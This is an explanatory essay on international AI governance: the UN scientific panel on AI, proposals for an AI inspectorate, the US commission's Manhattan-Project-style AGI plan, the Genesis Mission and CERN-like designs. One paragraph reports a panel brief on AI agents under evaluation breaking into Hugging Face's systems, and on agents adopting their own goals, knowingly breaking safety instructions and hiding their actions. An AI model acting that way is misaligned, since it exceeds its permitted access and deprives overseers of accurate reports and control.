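Governments have made much more progress on assessment than on inspection. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 28 countries agreed to commission what became the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The IPCC inspired the report, but it began without the IPCC's fixed procedures or permanent organization.

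The UN General Assembly created a more formal body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts first met in March 2026, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compared it with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The new panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, which receive less scientific scrutiny.

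The panel is also more independent of governments than the IPCC. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running it, but richer countries opposed any way for governments to influence it. This independence should make it harder for governments to weaken the panel's findings, but it also makes the findings easier to ignore, because no government has approved them line by line. The panel's independence from companies is less certain, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The founding resolution did not set out how the panel would decide its rules of procedure.

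The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from AI science and the economy to security and human rights. The panel warned that governments may get clear evidence only after their chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticized the report for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it, and feared that policies based on the report would then fail to hold those people accountable.

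In September the panel showed that it could work quickly by publishing a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was about basic security failures. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It doubted that today's safeguards would hold against more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel had no power to make any company change its training methods.

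Governments do not appear to have agreed on an inspectorate. World leaders at the UN that month called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical measures. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate to lead the UN wanted AI rules like those for nuclear weapons. Antonelli (2026), in *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada*, reported that about 400 scientists asked in October for an international body to inspect AI systems and isolate models from the internet. That month, Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the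 technology's spread is hard to control.

### Enforcement first, or several bodies?

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI call a CERN for AI a distraction. They expect governments would pay only for a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, and that this would do little for safety. Merging those companies into one international project and pausing all other work might help, but they consider this unrealistic. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspectorate to check that developers comply. They assume that AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from a lack of research.

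That assumption is doubtful. OpenAI described making a superintelligence safe as an open research question in 2023, and the UN panel found in 2026 that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but AI inspectors would need reliable tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. A laboratory such as the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed could develop those tests. The campaigners' objection is therefore stronger against laboratories meant to compete with companies than against those meant to study safety.

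Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with no one in charge, and don't think governments should look for a single institution. Separate groups would assess the science, set standards, share the benefits of AI and deal with security threats. Each could have different members, and some could start work without a treaty. Klein and Patrick accept that this would leave gaps and duplicate work, and that governments could choose whichever body suited them. They also want experts to look for gaps in existing research before anyone pays for a laboratory like CERN.

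Belfield would also combine the inspectorate and the chip agreement with a joint AI project for the United States and its allies. Access to chips would give countries a reason to join all three.

The campaigners' main worry remains even if the work is divided up. Governments can create a panel or a laboratory without the consent of the country where a company is training the model campaigners fear, and can point to either as proof that they have acted. For an inspectorate, that country has to accept limits on its own industry, so governments are likely to leave it until last.

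## How does a CERN for AI differ from a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program?

An IAEA for AI would require the United States to accept limits on its AI companies. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended speeding up those companies through a national crash program to reach AGI.

### What the Commission recommended

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This comes first in a list of ten priorities drawn from the report's 32 recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but their vote covered the whole document, most of which concerns trade, Taiwan and the Chinese military.

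The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These standards differ, because a system that matched an ordinary person at everything would meet the first and fall far short of the second. The difference matters in a crash program because the people running it have to know when they have finished.

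Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. The secretary of defense would also give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings that let the US government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A company making chips or electrical equipment would have to fill DX orders before other orders, including most of the Pentagon's. But a priority rating only helps while few buyers have one. If the DX rating covered everything that AI companies buy, they would gain an advantage over other industries and weapons programs but little over each other.

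The recommendation gives no budget, deadline or lead agency, and it doesn't mention safety or how anyone would keep control of the finished system. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategies.

### The commissioners' reasons

Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the other commissioners, told Axios that everyone in AI seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to get there first. Asked about the danger of losing control of it, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but preferred that the American government have AGI rather than the Chinese government. That preference doesn't address the danger, because which government built the system matters much less if nobody can control it.

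Kuiken also argued that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Randall Schriver, another commissioner, worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg warned that Chinese progress toward AGI could shift the global balance of power, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

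### What happened next

Congress does not appear to have set up the program, and the closest it came was to require the Pentagon to study AGI. The compromise defense bill for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a steering committee of senior defense officials to examine what AGI and other advanced AI would mean for the military (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add plans for how the Pentagon should respond to an AI crisis, including coordination with AI developers, but neither measure funds building AGI.

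The Commission's ideas can take years to become law. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken credited the Commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies that Congress had still not passed at the time. So the lack of action on AGI after two years doesn't prove that Congress has rejected the plan, though the Commission seems to be no longer pursuing it.

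USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) again lists ten priorities, and none of the nine public ones is an AGI program. The tenth, on competition in advanced technology, is classified, so it may still include one. The public list does include a similar race in quantum computing, a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. This goal is better designed than the one for AGI because it has a date, names three uses in which quantum computers should outperform ordinary ones (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science) and lists the laboratories and training that Congress should fund. On AI, the Commission asked for tighter export controls, including a rule that foreign customers could rent the most powerful chips through the cloud but not buy them.

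The 2026 report, published on 18 November, makes 30 recommendations. Those on AI are mostly defensive, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The Commission wants independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (models anyone can download) in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wants to require companies exporting advanced chips to China to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity Americans needed. Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention an AGI program.

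The Commission's picture of the competition has changed too. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on manufacturing. It argues that open models let Chinese manufacturers use AI widely without the best chips, and that the data their factories then produce could give China a lasting advantage. In August the Commission said China's treatment of data as a national asset might put it ahead of the United States, as Chen reported in *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage* (2026). This kind of competition has no set endpoint, and a country could lose it even after reaching AGI first.

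### Four differences from CERN

CERN belongs to 25 states, each with a vote, while the Commission's program would belong to the United States alone. Allies might still contribute, as Britain and Canada did to the Manhattan Project, but their position would depend on American goodwill. In 1946, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. CERN's members have a treaty to protect them from being cut off in this way.

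CERN has to publish its results, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret. The Commission did not ask for secrecy, but it's hard to see how its program could do without it. If the aim is to acquire AGI before China, publishing the methods would defeat the purpose.

Ownership is less clear. CERN owns its accelerators, and its members decide together how to use them. Kuiken's description of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo as contracts with industry is fair, since DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium plant and private companies built most of the Moon rockets and spacecraft. But the government owned the plant and was the only possible customer for its plutonium. AI companies own their models and sell them to millions of people. A government that paid for part of the development might get only a license to use the resulting models, unless Congress wrote stronger rights into the contracts.

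The last difference is how the projects treat rivals. CERN began working with Soviet physicists in the 1960s, during the Cold War, and ended its cooperation with Russia only in 2024. The Commission's program would exist to beat China. Yet many proposals for a CERN for AI would also leave China out, including LAION's plan for a shared supercomputer and the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint. China would probably see a large laboratory restricted to American allies as a rival project, even if its founders called it a CERN.

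### What an Apollo program would change

Few writers have developed the Apollo analogy for AI. Choosing Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project as a model would make quite a large difference, but Kuiken named the two together as if they were interchangeable.

On the Apollo model, a civilian agency would run the program, Congress would debate its budget in public, and outsiders would hear about its failures. The government would announce a goal that people could watch it reach. The goal could be something other than AGI, such as an AI system that meets a demanding safety standard or helps cure a particular disease. Critics could also object before the work was finished, a chance that hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project had.

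An Apollo program for AI could be civilian and public, but it would still be a national race, as Apollo was. In September 1963 President Kennedy suggested to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, but they never did. Even a public program could therefore put as much pressure on China to keep up as a secret one would.

An AGI project would also be harder to keep open than Apollo was. The Moon landings gave the United States prestige, a great deal of engineering experience and lunar samples, and a country that loses such a race can live with the result. A working AGI would be useful every day afterward, in war as well as in business, so whoever was building it would have strong reasons to stop sharing information as they got close. Apollo could be open partly because a Moon landing endangered only the astronauts.

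### The Genesis Mission

US officials compare one government AI program, the Genesis Mission, to both projects. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order likens the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, also mentioned Apollo.

Despite the comparisons, the Genesis Mission is a program to apply AI to science, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and data on one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The mission's subjects include energy, materials and biotechnology.

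Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). The agencies include NASA and the departments of energy, agriculture and health. The July funding covered 278 projects. Republicans on the committee presented the mission as a way to stay ahead of China, but members split along party lines over research funding in general.

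The Genesis Mission, which the US government calls a Manhattan Project, has hundreds of projects and no single product. It has little in common with the Manhattan Project beyond its connection to the national laboratories, some of which began as Manhattan Project sites. It is much closer to RAISE, which the EU calls a CERN for AI and which also tries to connect existing laboratories. Unlike RAISE, the Genesis Mission is a national program. It has dozens of times the funding of the RAISE pilot, and its official statements mention China much more often.

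### How the money compares

| | Period | Approximate amount in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | To the end of 1945 | $37 billion |
| Apollo | To 1973 | $260 billion |
| Genesis Mission | Commitments by July 2026 | Over $5 billion |
| Capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | Well over $500 billion |

The historical figures are rough. They adjust for US consumer price inflation as if the government had spent all the Manhattan Project money in 1945 and all the Apollo money in 1966, when NASA's budget peaked. The companies' figure includes some warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, though AI data centers account for much of it.

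Four companies together spend about as much every month as the Manhattan Project cost in total, and they spend the equivalent of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion in less than four days. Only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb in the 1940s, whereas investors are already paying for the pursuit of AGI. A new federal program of a few tens of billions of dollars would therefore not change the pace of AGI development very much.

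The government has authority that companies lack. It can speed up permits for power plants, put AI orders ahead of others, share classified information and help protect data centers from spies. The DX rating is therefore a more important part of the Commission's proposal than the contracts. A government could also use its authority to merge competing projects or slow them down, though the Commission did not suggest this.

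These sums also weaken one argument for a CERN for AI. CERN was created to share a cost that no member could bear alone. That reason still holds for European governments and for universities that want to study advanced AI, but the leading American companies can raise money without a treaty, so they would need some other reason to join.

### Objections to the Manhattan Project model

Some people have wanted a Manhattan Project for AI safety rather than for AGI. Kaushik and Korda, cited by Maas and Villalobos, object that a crash program needs a single goal, and researchers don't agree on one for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The physicists at Los Alamos could argue about methods, but they shared the goal of making a bomb explode and could easily tell whether they had met it.

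The Commission's plan avoids this objection by setting a goal for capability alone, and that is its main weakness. Managers who have to deliver AGI quickly will be tempted to put off work on alignment, because it has no clear test and progress on capability is easier to measure. Congress could reduce the temptation by writing safety requirements into the contracts, but the recommendation doesn't ask it to.

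A secret AGI program might also give the United States a much shorter lead than the Manhattan Project did, unless its security was far better than that of Los Alamos. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied the atomic bomb's development for lessons about other technologies, points out that the Manhattan Project failed to keep its work secret from the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb used a design stolen by spies, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and it did not test the bomb until August 1949, four years after the first American test. Someone who steals the weights of a trained AI model needs only the chips to run it. Supporters of a government program can fairly reply that companies' secrets are already exposed and that such a program could guard them more closely.

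Rivals may also try to stop a program they know about. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would respond if the United States were building a system that could give it permanent dominance. China might sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks on data centers, and the confrontation could escalate. The Manhattan Project faced less of this risk because Germany and Japan knew little about its progress. A program that Congress debates and funds, and that needs data centers visible from space, can't rely on the same secrecy.

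### The evidence about China

These risks might be worth taking if China were close to winning. Soon after the 2024 report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the Commission had offered little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. The report called the two countries "neck and neck" across critical technologies, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. In AI, however, the Commission found that the United States led in most of the things development needs, including computing power, algorithms and training data, while China was advancing rapidly.

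Two years later, without a crash program, the Commission still considered China's shortage of computing power "substantial" and attributed it mostly to American export controls, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). The same report found that the Chinese military was trying hard to get Nvidia's best chips, and that Chinese companies were using them remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. This is good evidence that China wants advanced AI and is willing to evade controls to get it, but weaker evidence of a government program to reach AGI. It also suggests that enforcing the controls would do more to preserve the American lead than starting a Manhattan Project.

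Kuiken would answer that waiting for proof is dangerous. DeepSeek's success did surprise many Americans only a couple of months after the Commission's 2024 report. But assuming that a rival is further ahead than it looks can justify a race whatever the evidence shows. The United States reasonably made the same assumption about Germany in 1942, and kept working on the bomb after that assumption turned out to be wrong.

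### Designs in between

An AI project can be very large and closely guarded without belonging to one country. In late 2024, Miles Brundage, who had worked on AGI policy at OpenAI, proposed that many countries and companies pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI securely, safely and in the interest of the whole world. Brundage called this a "CERN for AI", but it also resembles the Manhattan Project because it would concentrate effort on the most advanced systems.

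Companies in a single project would no longer have to race each other, so they could take longer over testing, and spies would have fewer places to attack. But one organization would hold a great deal of power, with no competitor to notice its mistakes. Companies would also have to give up control of what may be the most valuable products in the world. Private spending is now so high that governments cannot easily pay them to do that, so it would probably take legal pressure or a frightening accident to bring them in.

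Belfield's plan is less ambitious and probably easier to start. The United States would lead a public-private partnership with its allies to carry out the largest training runs. Belfield expects the partnership to be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country. It would work alongside Belfield's inspection agency and chip agreement.

Legitimacy would depend on how much power the allies had. The partnership would be a Manhattan Project with foreign contributors if the United States alone could decide when to train a model, who could use it and whether to share it. Giving the allies votes on those decisions, as CERN's members have, would make it a real joint laboratory, but the American companies and the US government would have less reason to agree to it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have some bargaining power because their companies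 make equipment, memory or chips that the project would need. China would be outside in either case. Belfield hopes the partnership would be less adversarial than a purely American project, but that depends on persuading Beijing that the allies could restrain Washington.
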